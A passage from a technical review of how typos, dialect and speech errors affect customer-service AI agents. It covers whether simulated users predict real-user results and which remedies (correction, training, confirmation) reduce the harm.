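Training on real conversations produced most of the improvement in how realistic the simulated customers' imperfections were. TRACER's additional training didn't reward misspelling, yet its simulated customers also seemed more human in their errors. Judges did no better than chance at telling TRACER's customers from real ones.

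These results don't show that TRACER makes the right number of typos. "Imperfections" also covers filler words, unfinished sentences and casual punctuation, and nobody counted each type separately. The judges' instructions listed typos as a sign of a human, which probably led the judges to cite clean text more often. The instructions also warned that a model might add typos deliberately to seem human ("reverse disguise"). A judge who reads a short conversation can hardly tell whether its writer misspells 2% or 5% of words, although that difference could matter in a test.

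### Who makes the errors, and when

Most typo filters give every user the same error rate. Real rates vary widely, as the touchscreen table shows. In the online samples without autocorrect, the standard deviation of the error rate was 3.79 points, larger than the average of 3.44. Because a rate can't fall below zero, a spread that large means many samples had few errors and some had a lot.

Suppose that customers misspell an average of 5% of words. The errors could be spread evenly, or a quarter of customers could misspell 20% of words while the rest make no errors. For messages of 15 words:

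| | Messages with a typo | Typo rate for those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54% | 5% |
| Concentrated | 0.25 × (1 − 0.80¹⁵) ≈ 24% | 20% |

The models Hu and colleagues tested tolerated typos in up to about 12% of words. If an assistant did the same, a test that gave every simulated customer the same 5% typo rate would show almost no loss in performance. But real typos are concentrated among some customers, so a quarter of them might be having trouble. A tester should therefore give each simulated customer a separate typo rate and keep it for the whole conversation. Real switches between languages cluster in a similar way.

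Different kinds of error also tend to occur together. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) builds profiles of writers instead of drawing each error independently. In these profiles, people with limited English make mistakes in both phrasing and spelling, while "lazy" users combine informal language with misspellings. The profiles are based partly on assumptions, but they produce more plausible messages than a formal, grammatical one with a typo in every fifth word.

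Autocorrect seems to have little effect on how many errors remain in the text. People with autocorrect fixed fewer errors themselves but left about as many as people without it (3.39% of keystrokes compared with 3.44%). This is weak evidence, because there were only 148 samples and people used their own keyboard settings.

The same person also types differently from one moment to the next. Shi and colleagues built a program called Typoist that simulates this by moving an imaginary eye and finger around a touchscreen keyboard. Its errors have three causes:

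- In a slip, the finger misses the key, taps twice or presses two keys in the wrong order. Faster typing makes slips more likely.
- In a lapse, the typist forgets a letter. The chance is 1 − e^(−kt), where t is the time since the typist last checked the text and k sets how forgetful the typist is.
- In a mistake, the typist misreads the text or the finger's position and leaves an error uncorrected.

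A tester could use such a program to simulate a customer who types carefully at first and then hurries. But the program doesn't yet reproduce every group's errors. When the researchers fitted it to the online typists without autocorrect, it left wrong letters in 6.38% of keystrokes, compared with 1.78% for the real people, and almost never added an extra letter.

Error rates may also depend on the subject of the conversation. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, simulated users tended to have more errors on the subjects where real users did, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.73 across 16 subjects. Part of this match may be due to the checker, which could flag technical terms as errors in both sets of messages.

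### Stress tests and representative samples

Typos can still be useful at an unrealistically high rate, because they help testers find the point where an assistant fails. At a realistic rate, a strong assistant may fail so rarely that a test of 400 messages can't distinguish the drop in performance from random variation. Heavier misspelling produces enough failures to study and makes it easier to compare two assistants.

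High error rates are also more realistic for some people. The errors of the typists with Parkinson's disease add up to about 21% of keystrokes. At that rate, roughly 69% of five-letter words would contain an error, which is close to MulTypo's highest setting. These typists couldn't correct their errors in the study, so their real messages would probably contain fewer, but a test based on the average customer would miss their difficulties.

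A tester can convert the results of a stress test into an estimate for ordinary customers by measuring the loss at several typo rates and weighting each by how common it is:

expected loss = sum of (share of messages at each rate × loss at that rate)

In Zhu and colleagues' tests of small models, neighbouring-key errors lowered accuracy by 7.7 points at a 5% rate, 13.0 at 10% and 24.8 at 20%. Suppose that 70% of messages have no typos and that 20%, 8% and 2% have these three rates. The expected loss is:

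0.20 × 7.7 + 0.08 × 13.0 + 0.02 × 24.8 ≈ 3.1 points

This is an eighth of the loss at the highest rate. The shares are invented, and the estimate would also be wrong if synthetic typos did more or less harm than real ones.

An adversarial search can't estimate how much real users' typos affect a model. The method in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024) uses only typos that people could plausibly make, such as a neighbouring key or a missing letter, but it tries many of them and keeps those that most push the model towards refusing to answer.

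Each kind of test therefore supports a different claim:

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the most harmful typos | A plausible typo can break the assistant | How often customers will make it |
| Random typos at increasing rates | Where performance starts to fall, and which assistant copes better with these typos | The loss for customers, unless the tester knows their error rates and the typos resemble theirs |
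| Real misspellings added to clean requests | Whether the assistant understands errors that people make | How often the errors occur, or how they cluster |
| Real messages compared with corrected copies | The loss from errors among the customers sampled | The breaking point, or the loss for groups missing from the sample |

A tester can draw messages at random from the assistant's logs, have a person correct only the spelling, and run both versions. This keeps the real mix, rate and clustering of errors, but most messages may contain no errors, so the test needs a large sample. The sample also has to include conversations that customers abandoned, or it will leave out people who gave up because of their typos.

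## Whether tests with synthetic users predict results with real ones

A simulated customer can write like a person and still be a poor tester. Suppose a simulator types exactly like Yusuf but accepts the first keyboard the agent offers. A judge would think a person wrote its messages, but the test would miss agents that pick the wrong keyboard. A simulator that writes stiffly but checks every detail would catch those agents.

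Whether a test with simulated customers is accurate enough also depends on what the tester wants to predict. If every agent scores ten points higher with simulated customers than with real ones, the test overstates success rates but still ranks the agents correctly, and it may correctly measure how much typos lower the scores.

### Lifelike behaviour and correct rankings

*SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured realism and ranking separately for simulated search engine users. The realism test measured how well a classifier could distinguish simulated sessions from 1,257 real ones, and the ranking test used each simulator's clicks to rank ten search systems. In the table, a detection score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than chance, and 1 means it was always right. The last column is calculated from the published rank correlations.

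| Simulated user | Detection score | Pairs of systems ranked correctly (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple click model | 0.58 | 40 |
| Clicks by position, ignoring relevance | 0.75 | 21 |
| Click model that stops when satisfied | 0.77 | 41 |
| Click model styled on a language model | 0.80 | 44 |

The simulator that was easiest to detect ranked systems best, while the one that ignored relevance was harder to detect but ranked them no better than chance. Across 48 runs on two collections, the detection score had almost no correlation with ranking quality (r = 0.09). Some kinds of realism did help, as simulators that clicked about as far down the results as real users tended to rank systems better. The reference ranking came from relevance judgements, not from live users, so these results show that a more realistic simulator can rank systems worse, but not how often this happens in customer service.

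Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found something similar with agents that build documents and apps. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, they compared six simulators using 351 real sessions, and the one that ranked agents best was not the one most faithful to real users. They also gave simulated users ten kinds of fault to see which ones existing measures would catch. Measures adapted from three earlier studies all missed a simulated user that favoured one agent, even though the bias changed the agents' scores and ranks. Two of the other faults were a change of writing style and a change of language, while the user's goal stayed the same. A wording test makes those changes on purpose, so it would fail a check that counts them as faults.

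### The same tasks with people in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, the researchers ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o playing both sides. They grouped the tasks by number of successes, from zero to five, and took three from each of the six groups. Each person did two tasks from the three harder groups and two from the three easier ones. The instructions left out personality and replaced customers' names with labels, such as "User b63" for Yusuf.

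The American participants were White people who said they mostly used Standard American English (SAE) and Black people who said they mostly used African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Most groups had about 40 people, but the group of AAVE speakers aged 55 or older had only 22.

| Age | Tasks completed, SAE | Tasks completed, AAVE | Calibration error in points, SAE | Calibration error in points, AAVE |
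|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55+ | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |

The task completion rate was 11.2 percentage points lower for AAVE speakers than for SAE speakers, and the gap grew from 8.2 points in the youngest group to 18.7 in the oldest. The overall difference was statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, task difficulty, and experience and use of AI, but the differences between countries were not. Participants in India, Nigeria and Kenya were all aged 18 to 34. The agent completed 46.2% of tasks in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, with calibration errors of 18.9, 17.6 and 15.6 points.

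The calibration error measures how far simulated results were from human ones:

calibration error = sum over levels of wᵢ × |humanᵢ − simulatedᵢ|

Here humanᵢ and simulatedᵢ are the success rates at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. For example, GPT-4o completed 39.0% of tasks with American participants at the level where it completed 60% in simulated runs, a difference of 21.0 points. If a sixth of the conversations were at this level, this difference would add 21.0 / 6 = 3.5 points to the total, which was 15.1 for all American participants. At the hardest level, by contrast, the agent never succeeded with the simulated user but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people.

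Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so the simulated average over the 18 tasks (50.0%) was within a point of the SAE speakers' average (50.6%), even though the calibration error for those speakers was 11.7. For AAVE speakers, the simulated average was 10.6 points too high.

Part of the calibration error probably comes from sorting tasks by only five runs. A task that the agent completes 30% of the time with simulated users has a 17% chance of failing all five (0.7⁵) and being placed in the hardest level. Five more simulated runs would probably include some successes, just as the human conversations did. The small number of runs can't easily explain why the error was larger for AAVE speakers, because the researchers compared both groups with the same simulated results.

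Results also depend on which model simulates the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, GPT-4o's success rate across all 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, a gap larger than many of the drops reported in wording tests.

### Dialect is only one possible cause

The agent completed fewer tasks for the AAVE speakers in this sample, but the study doesn't show that their wording was the reason. The researchers didn't count dialect features or typos in the messages, and some people who speak AAVE may have typed to the agent in standard English. The 11.2-point gap is close to the 11.6 points GPT-4o lost on ReDial's AAVE questions, but that could be a coincidence.

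The agent took the right action with a wrong detail in 39.0% of AAVE speakers' conversations and 25.2% of SAE speakers'. This difference could arise because the agent misread dialect or typos, or because customers chose a different item or left out a detail. The groups were almost the same on the style features that the researchers did count. AAVE speakers averaged 12.4 words per message and SAE speakers 12.6, and about a fifth of each group's messages contained a polite phrase.

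How a user approaches the task can also decide whether it succeeds. In Yusuf's task, the shop allows one exchange per order, so a customer who mentions the thermostat only after exchanging the keyboard will probably fail, whatever dialect they use. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and blamed the user alone for 62.2% and the agent alone for 24.5%. In 45 failed simulated conversations, they blamed the user alone for 40.0% and the agent alone for 48.9%. People misunderstood the instructions or followed only part of them, which has little to do with spelling or grammar.

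Familiarity with AI is also hard to rule out. The statistical model adjusted for it using only participants' own reports of their experience and use. Two people who use a chatbot every week may differ greatly in how well they can steer one.

### Human style and human results

In the larger comparison, Zhou and colleagues' *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* tested a GPT-5.2 agent on all 165 original τ-bench tasks with 451 Americans as users. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Of the messages people wrote, 29.0% had three words or fewer and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% of those from GPT-4o as a simulated user.

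These differences alone don't explain the gap in success, because the simulators also gave more information at the start and cooperated more. The study's scores for its 31 simulators allow a more direct check. One score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely a simulator's style matches people's in features such as message length, politeness and dashes, but not spelling. Another is a calibration error like the one above.

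| Simulated user | Likeness of style | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 60.8 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 9.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 8.1 |
| One group of people compared with another | 87.4 | 8.1 |

Of the 31 simulators, Qwen3-235B had the most human style and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the least human. But tests with Claude as the simulated user gave results closer to those with real people than tests with Qwen did, and about as close as the results from different groups of people were to each other. Across all the simulators, the correlation between human style and calibration error, calculated from the published figures, is almost exactly zero. The calibration errors are typically uncertain by two or three points, which could hide a weak relationship but probably not a strong one.

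Prompting a simulator to act more like a person didn't help in a small test either. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5 mini to vary its tone, reveal information gradually, express doubt and push back. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, but the share with dashes rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. The calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points. The prompt changed both behaviour and style, so it's unclear which change increased the error.

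### Assistants trained with different simulated users

Suh and colleagues tested simulators by training assistants with them. They trained copies of a small Qwen model in conversations with different simulated users, using language-model judges to reward helpful replies. Then 283 people worked on writing such as blog posts with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

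The study with people compared three assistants: the original, one trained with a role-playing simulator, and one trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages. The role-playing simulator's prompt mentioned misspellings only as one of several mistakes users might make. The table compares people's choices with the gains in judges' scores, out of 100, when the same assistants talked to simulated users. The simulator in the third column learned from a separate set of real messages and was not used to train either assistant.

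| Comparison | Gain with the role-player | Gain with a simulator trained on real messages | People's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-player, against original | 20.0 | 11.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with real-message simulator, against original | 20.2 | 21.7 | 58.1% |
| Trained with real-message simulator, against trained with role-player | 0.2 | 9.8 | 57.3% |

In tests with the role-player, the two trained assistants seemed equally good, but people preferred the one trained with the real-message simulator. Tests with the real-message simulator predicted this preference. Tests with both simulators also predicted that training with the role-player would improve the original assistant, but people noticed no clear improvement. The comparison is imperfect because the simulated conversations covered many topics and the human ones covered only writing.

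A different simulator gave each simulated user a persona, such as an impatient person or the careless typist who misspells one word in five. No assistant trained with it was tested with live users. On real conversations from WildBench, the assistant trained with these personas beat the one trained without them 51.0% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. The personas as a group therefore made little difference, but this result doesn't establish whether the typist alone had an effect.

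### Would typos or dialect make the results more accurate?

No published study seems to have added only typos or only dialect to a simulated user and checked whether the results moved closer to those from real people. The nearest test is by Dou and colleagues, whose user profiles could include writing style, such as spelling, grammar, punctuation and vocabulary. They measured the correlation between ratings of assistants from simulated conversations and ratings by people.

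| Simulated user | Maths tutoring | Writing documents |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Writing style | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Interaction style, such as how often the user asks for clarification | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Target message length only | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Writing style helped least in both tasks, and its small gains could be due to chance because the correlations come from only 27 groups of conversations. In tutoring, combining writing style with a target length produced the most human-looking messages, but the correlation was only 0.63. Dou and colleagues take the weak effect of writing style as a sign that modern models tolerate surface variation. Another possible reason is that their simulated users had difficulty making grammar mistakes, so the assistants may not have seen many.

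*Lost in Simulation* found that changing the simulated user's prompt reduced calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. Asking the simulated user to be less polite lowered the error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Adding a local name and city lowered the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants and raised it by 8.6 for Kenyans, although the researchers saw no obvious change in the language. If the error can change by about 8 points without an obvious change in language, a similar improvement after adding typos would be weak evidence that the typos caused it.

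A simulator can also match the real average for the wrong reason. Most general-purpose simulators in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* made the tasks too easy, so almost any added difficulty would bring their success rates closer to the real users' 63.6%. A tester could close the gap by adding enough typos, even if real customers failed because they misunderstood the shop's policy. The same typos would make the prediction worse for the SAE speakers in *Lost in Simulation*, whose average the simulator already matched.

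A better study would measure the effect of wording with real users as well as simulated ones. People would chat with an agent through a relay that corrects their spelling in a randomly chosen half of the conversations before the agent reads the messages. The users, their strategies and their experience with AI would be the same on average in both halves, so the difference in success would measure the effect of their typos. For dialect, people who use both AAVE and SAE could write in one variety for some tasks and the other for the rest, in random order.

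The researchers would then run the same tasks with simulated users, once with errors and once without. They would take the rate and mix of errors from a separate group of people, so that they couldn't tune the simulator to match the results it was meant to predict. If correcting typos raised the success rate by about three points with both real and simulated users, the drop measured in simulation would be a good predictor of the real one, even if the overall success rates differed. Repeating this with several agents would show whether the simulator also predicts which agents' success rates fall most.

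Such a study would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two success rates near p, each version needs roughly this many conversations:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

If p is 50%, detecting an 11-point gap takes about 330 conversations per version, which is within the range of the studies above. Detecting a three-point loss from typos takes about 4,400. That number would fall somewhat if each person did tasks under both versions, and recruiting people who make many typos would make the effect larger and so easier to detect.

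## Making assistants less fragile

Developers can deal with typos, dialect and transcription errors before the message reaches the model, during training, while the model answers, or in the conversation with the customer. A remedy can narrow the gap between scores on clean messages and on their altered versions merely by lowering the clean score, so developers have to check both scores.

### Correcting the message first

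The simplest remedy is a program that corrects the message before the assistant reads it. This works with any assistant, including one the business can't retrain. Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, built a corrector from prompts alone. A language model made flawed versions of arithmetic questions, and a model then wrote an instruction for turning them back into the originals. The assistant used this instruction to correct each new question, then answered it with the help of a second instruction, also written by a model.

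The table shows average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic problems. With clean questions and a plain prompt, it was 84.3%.

| Change to the question | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Correct, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled or wrong letters | 77.5% | 80.2% | 82.2% |
| Look-alike symbols | 76.0% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| Homophones | 72.2% | 79.0% | 81.7% |
| Neighbouring words swapped | 78.4% | 79.9% | 80.2% |

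Correction recovers much of the loss, but it beats step-by-step reasoning by only 0.3 to 2.7 points. Some of that gain probably comes from the second instruction. On one of the six sets, the method scored 95.0% with letter errors, higher than the plain prompt's 90.5% on clean questions, which spelling correction alone is unlikely to explain. On another set, with look-alike symbols, the method lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 82.5%. The corrector had also learned from the same kinds of error used in the test, so it may do worse on other kinds.

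Tidying up speech is less promising. In Hu and colleagues' tests, using a Qwen model to tidy casual spoken wording recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, and using a Llama model slightly increased the loss. On programming problems, accuracy fell by 11.0 points with the Llama rewrites, compared with 6.2 points with the unedited wording. Hu and colleagues advise makers of dictation tools to remove hesitations sparingly and not to restructure what the user said.

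Wrong words in a transcript are a different problem, because they are usually real words that sound like the right ones. Singh, Zaki and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Phonetic Error Correction of Noisy ASR*, limit the corrector to similar-sounding words. Their system, G-SPIN, has three steps:

1. A language model hides each word in turn and estimates how likely that word is in its context. The system flags up to five words with a probability below 1%.
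2. A network trained on which sounds resemble each other lists possible replacements for each flagged word.
3. A formula ranks the replacements by how well they fit the sentence, how close their spelling is to the transcript and how common they are. A larger language model then picks one from the list, which also includes the original word.

On English recordings with added noise, G-SPIN lowered the word error rate from 60% to 32%, compared with 39% for a method that relied on a language model's own rewriting. Results also improved in Spanish, Telugu and Hindi. In separate English samples, the error rate fell from 51% to 19% where the errors involved names. It fell only from 73% to 71% where the recogniser had dropped words, because the text contains no trace of those words.

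These transcripts were far worse than those in the synthetic-speech tests described earlier, where recognisers got 3% to 8% of words wrong. At a 5% error rate, a 20-word message has one wrong word on average, so if the system flagged five words, about four would have been transcribed correctly. The gain would be smaller, and the corrector would have more chances to introduce errors.

### When the corrector changes a correct name

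Suppose a caller says "This is Ana Streat" and the recogniser gets it right. In this context, a language model might give "Streat" a probability of 0.0001 and "Street" a probability of 0.002. "Streat" is below the 1% limit, so the system flags it, and "Street" sounds the same. G-SPIN's formula is:

score = ln(probability) − 2 × (spelling distance) + 0.5 × (frequency)

The spelling distance is the share of letters that differ, which is one in six here. If frequency runs from 0 to 1, with 0 for "Streat" and 0.9 for "Street", the scores are:

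Streat: −9.2 − 0 + 0 = −9.2

Street: −6.2 − 0.3 + 0.45 ≈ −6.1

Correction replaces "Streat" with the more common word "Street". The larger model could still keep "Streat", but the sentence contains no evidence for that spelling. If the name is changed, the agent searches for Ana Street and finds nobody, or finds a different customer. A spelling corrector could do the same to a product code, for example by changing "KLIK-4" to "CLICK-4". The agent has little reason to question the corrected message because it looks flawless.

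A corrector can therefore do more harm than good even if it fixes most errors. Suppose that 5% of surnames arrive misspelled and the corrector repairs 80% of them, which helps 4 customers in 100. If it wrongly changes a share b of the other 95%, the harm equals the benefit when:

0.95 × b = 0.04, so b ≈ 4.2%

A corrector that changes more than about one in 24 correct surnames to a wrong one would leave the business worse off. Word error rate can hide this because it combines the errors removed with the errors added. A developer can reduce the risk by giving the agent both versions of the message, the corrected one for understanding the request and the original for copying values into tool calls. Looking for close matches in the shop's customer list instead of a general dictionary also helps.

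### Changing the dialect or changing the model

*DialUp!* (Bafna, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of handling dialect when translating into English. It tests them on 49 language varieties, each related to a widely used language, as Sicilian is to Italian. One method uses a bilingual dictionary to replace dialect words with standard ones. The other trains the model on artificial dialects, which requires no real dialect text. A program creates these dialects by changing the sounds, word endings and small grammatical words in standard text. For example, it turns "sapendo ciò che sta per accadere" ("knowing what is about to happen") into "sapemdo ciò che zta ber accadere".

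The table shows average gains in BLEU, the translation score, for varieties that each model originally translated poorly.

| Method | M2M | Aya-23 |
|---|---|---|
| *Score before any change* | 10.7 | 14.0 |
| More training on standard text | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Training on random changes | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Training on artificial dialects | +4.1 | +3.2 |
| Replacing small grammatical words | +4.3 | +1.3 |
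| Replacing other words | +0.5 | −1.9 |
| Artificial dialects, plus replacing small grammatical words | +6.1 | +4.1 |

Random changes barely helped, so artificial dialects apparently have to resemble real ones. Training improved translation for more varieties than word replacement did, which helped some greatly but harmed others. Replacement often made translations worse when the model already handled the variety well, as with French and Spanish, though a developer can switch it off for those. The results may not apply to an assistant that receives messages in English dialects, because current models probably handle these much better than the two translation models handled Sicilian.

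Unlike fixing typos, rewriting dialect into standard English also treats a variety of the language as an error. "The keyboard be disconnecting" is grammatical in African American Vernacular English, where "be" indicates that the fault keeps happening. A grammar corrector that changes it to "the keyboard is disconnecting" removes that information. The rewriting step can also introduce mistakes, and it doesn't make the assistant itself any better at understanding these customers.

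One reply is that rewriting dialect is translation, and translating a Spanish message doesn't imply that the Spanish was wrong. This is a fair defence of a system that knows the dialect and writes "keeps disconnecting", but not of a general grammar corrector. Another reply is that a business that can't retrain its assistant can still help customers now by rewriting their messages, without showing them the rewritten text. Hiding it may spare customers the insult of being corrected, but it also prevents them from noticing when the meaning has changed. A business that rewrites dialect should therefore give the agent the original as well. Training on dialect avoids the problem, and it restored most of the lost performance in the small models that Ziems and colleagues tested.

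### Training on altered messages

The usual training that turns a language model into an assistant doesn't seem to protect it from typos. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* compares models before and after this training. The trained versions scored higher on clean text, but typos often lowered their scores at least as much as those of the untrained versions. On arithmetic, the trained Gemma models fell from about 48% to 33% when 40% of words had typos. Splitting words into single letters when the model reads them did not close the dialect gap in Yang's tests.

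Developers can instead train a model to answer altered and clean messages the same way. Hu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer clean questions, kept the correct answers, and trained the model to give the same answers to the spoken versions. They trained only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, which takes much less computation than retraining the whole model. The table shows accuracy on versions they had not used in training.

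| Training | Clean | Casual speech | Prepared talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 57.2% | 60.2% |
| Larger adapter, stronger training | 58.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Smaller adapter, lighter training | 60.3% | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| The same, also matching the model's internal values to the clean version | 60.2% | 56.5% | 58.2% |

Stronger training closed the gap mainly by lowering the clean score, which fell 2.9 points while accuracy on casual speech rose only 1.1. Lighter training didn't help with speech at all. Penalising attention to fillers made no difference either. Hu and colleagues conclude that lightweight adaptation can't remove the harm. Their results support this only for spoken wording in one small model, and a developer who retrained a whole model on more varied data might do better.

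*AgentRobustBench* also tests a training method called ToolRL-DR. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and earns rewards, here for choosing the right tool and arguments. The researchers started with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and an existing set of 4,000 clean requests. They replaced the requests with altered versions covering 16 of the benchmark's 22 kinds of change, including typos, paraphrases and misleading tool information. They left out the other six, which are errors that occur when a tool runs.

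Compared with the same model trained on clean requests, the loss from misleading tool information fell about 26%, from 45.0 to 33.1 points. The loss from tool errors fell about 27%, from 31.5 to 23.1 points, although training included no such errors. Accuracy on clean requests stayed about the same.

The researchers attribute the second improvement to persistence, because the model more often tried again after a tool failed. The drawback is that, across all the tests with tool errors, failures with a wrong call rose from 428 to about 462, while failures with no call fell from 380 to about 240. The benchmark scores both as 0, but in a shop only a wrong call could change someone's order.

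The benefit for wording is much less certain:

| Training requests | Clean | With typos | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 63.8% | 56.3% | 64.3% |
| Half altered | 65.8% | 57.3% | 62.3% |
| All altered | 64.3% | 60.3% | 65.3% |

Typos lowered the score of the model trained only on altered requests by 4.0 points, compared with 7.5 for the clean-trained model and 8.5 for the model trained on the mixture. On misspelled requests, the model trained only on altered requests had 8 more successes out of 199 than the clean-trained model, a gain of 4 points. The standard error is about 3.5 points by Wang's rule of thumb, so this gain could easily be chance. Only about one training request in 16 contained typos, and more might have helped. Paraphrasing hadn't lowered the clean-trained model's score, so there was no loss to recover.

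Training can also teach a model which language to reply in. Oh and colleagues, who built the reply-language test *OLA*, made 1,079 pairs of answers to messages that mixed Korean and English. In each pair, only one answer was in the language that supplied the message's grammar. They trained a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer that answer.

| Message | Right language before | Right language after |
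|---|---|---|
| English with Korean words | 57.4% | 66.3% |
| Korean with English words | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| English with Chinese words | 32.5% | 49.1% |
| Korean instruction about an English text | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| English instruction about a Korean text | 47.9% | 43.8% |

The paper's text gives somewhat different figures for the first and third rows, but the gains are similar. The improvement for Chinese is encouraging because the training pairs contained no Chinese. But about a third of the replies to English messages with Korean words were still in the wrong language. The training also made the model worse at handling English instructions about a Korean text, so developers should check the kinds of message that the training pairs don't cover.

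### Reasoning, examples and instructions

Giving a model time to reason needs no retraining. For Qwen3-8B, Hu and colleagues measured these losses, each from the clean score in the same mode:

| Change | Points lost without reasoning | Points lost with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Random letter | 7.3 | no measurable loss |
| Neighbouring key | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Fillers added | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Prepared talk | 4.3 | 4.3 |
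| Casual speech | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Compressed speech | 27.0 | 33.5 |

Reasoning removed nearly all the loss from typing errors but little of the loss from speech. Accuracy on speech still improved because reasoning raised the clean score, from 78.7% to 88.4%. Accuracy on casual speech rose by about as much, from 72.3% to 82.9%, and accuracy on compressed speech rose slightly, from 51.7% to 54.9%.

Hu and colleagues say this pattern occurs because reasoning repairs changes that keep the original tokens. That doesn't fit random letters well, since they break tokens too. A simpler explanation is that a model can often work out a misspelled word from the rest of the question, but can't recover a fact that compression has removed. It's also uncertain whether reasoning helps stronger models handle typos, because it increased GPT-5.4's loss from typos in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Reasoning also takes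 time, and voice agents have little time to respond.

Adding solved examples to the prompt doesn't make a model more tolerant of typos. The MulTypo study tested models with zero, one, three or five examples. Scores for Gemma and Qwen rose with up to three examples, but the gap between clean and misspelled questions hardly changed. For OLMo, extra examples didn't seem to help and sometimes lowered the scores. Ordinary examples show a model how to do a task, which may not help it read a misspelled word.

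Written rules can help one model and harm another. Oh and colleagues told five models to reply in the language whose grammar the message uses, then added four examples. The table shows how often each model replied in English to English messages containing Korean words.

| Model | No rules | Rules | Rules and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.7% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.4% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
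| OLMo 3.1 | 57.4% | 34.1% | 38.4% |
| EXAONE 4 | 52.3% | 45.7% | 48.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75.2% | 26.0% | 2.7% |

Asking the models to choose a language before answering didn't reliably help either. More than 92% of the replies were in the language the model had chosen, so replies in the wrong language usually came from a wrong choice. The models rarely use the wrong language when the prompt specifies which one to use, so it is safer to let customers set their language and include that setting in the prompt.

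### Checking with the customer

If a message contains the wrong surname or order number, often only the customer can correct it. Ray and Barres compared voice agents that chose when to check a detail with agents that followed a fixed procedure: ask for the detail, have the caller spell it or read it back, correct any mistake, get confirmation and only then save it.

On a normal line, the procedure raised the share of correct records by 15 to 37 points, depending on the agent. The share of tasks an agent got right in all three conditions (a normal line, a noisy line and an interrupting caller) rose from 14–41% to 37–54%. The procedure added 21 to 28 seconds per call, or roughly one to three minutes for each additional correct record. In an earlier sample, 90% of calls had lasted less than two minutes. The procedure also delays callers whose details the agent heard correctly the first time.

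When the agents chose when to check, they didn't always check the right details. OpenAI's stronger setting checked 66% of the details it had misheard, but also 50% of those it had heard correctly. More reasoning raised OpenAI's rate of success in all three conditions from 15.0% to 20.0% when the agent chose when to check, but lowered it from 45.5% to 38.5% with the fixed procedure.

Checking also fails often. Among 347 details that agents first heard wrongly, the share that ended up correct was:

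| What the agent did | Ended up correct |
|---|---|
| No check | 10% |
| Asked for the spelling | 24% |
| Read the value back | 26% |
| Both | 35% |

The agents chose when to check, so these figures don't prove that doing both works best. They may have checked the hardest details most thoroughly, in which case the table understates the benefit. In many of the failures, the agent repeated its mistake or invented a new value after the caller corrected it. The simulated callers also corrected every wrong read-back, but a real caller in a hurry might say yes to the wrong address.

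Checking each detail as soon as the agent records it can catch some of these mistakes. In tasks with several details, agents that followed the fixed procedure got everything right 64% of the time, and 82% when the system also checked each detail before moving on and let the agent try again. A shop can do this with a surname or order number it already has on file. For a new address, it could check that the street exists, but only the customer can confirm that it's the right one.
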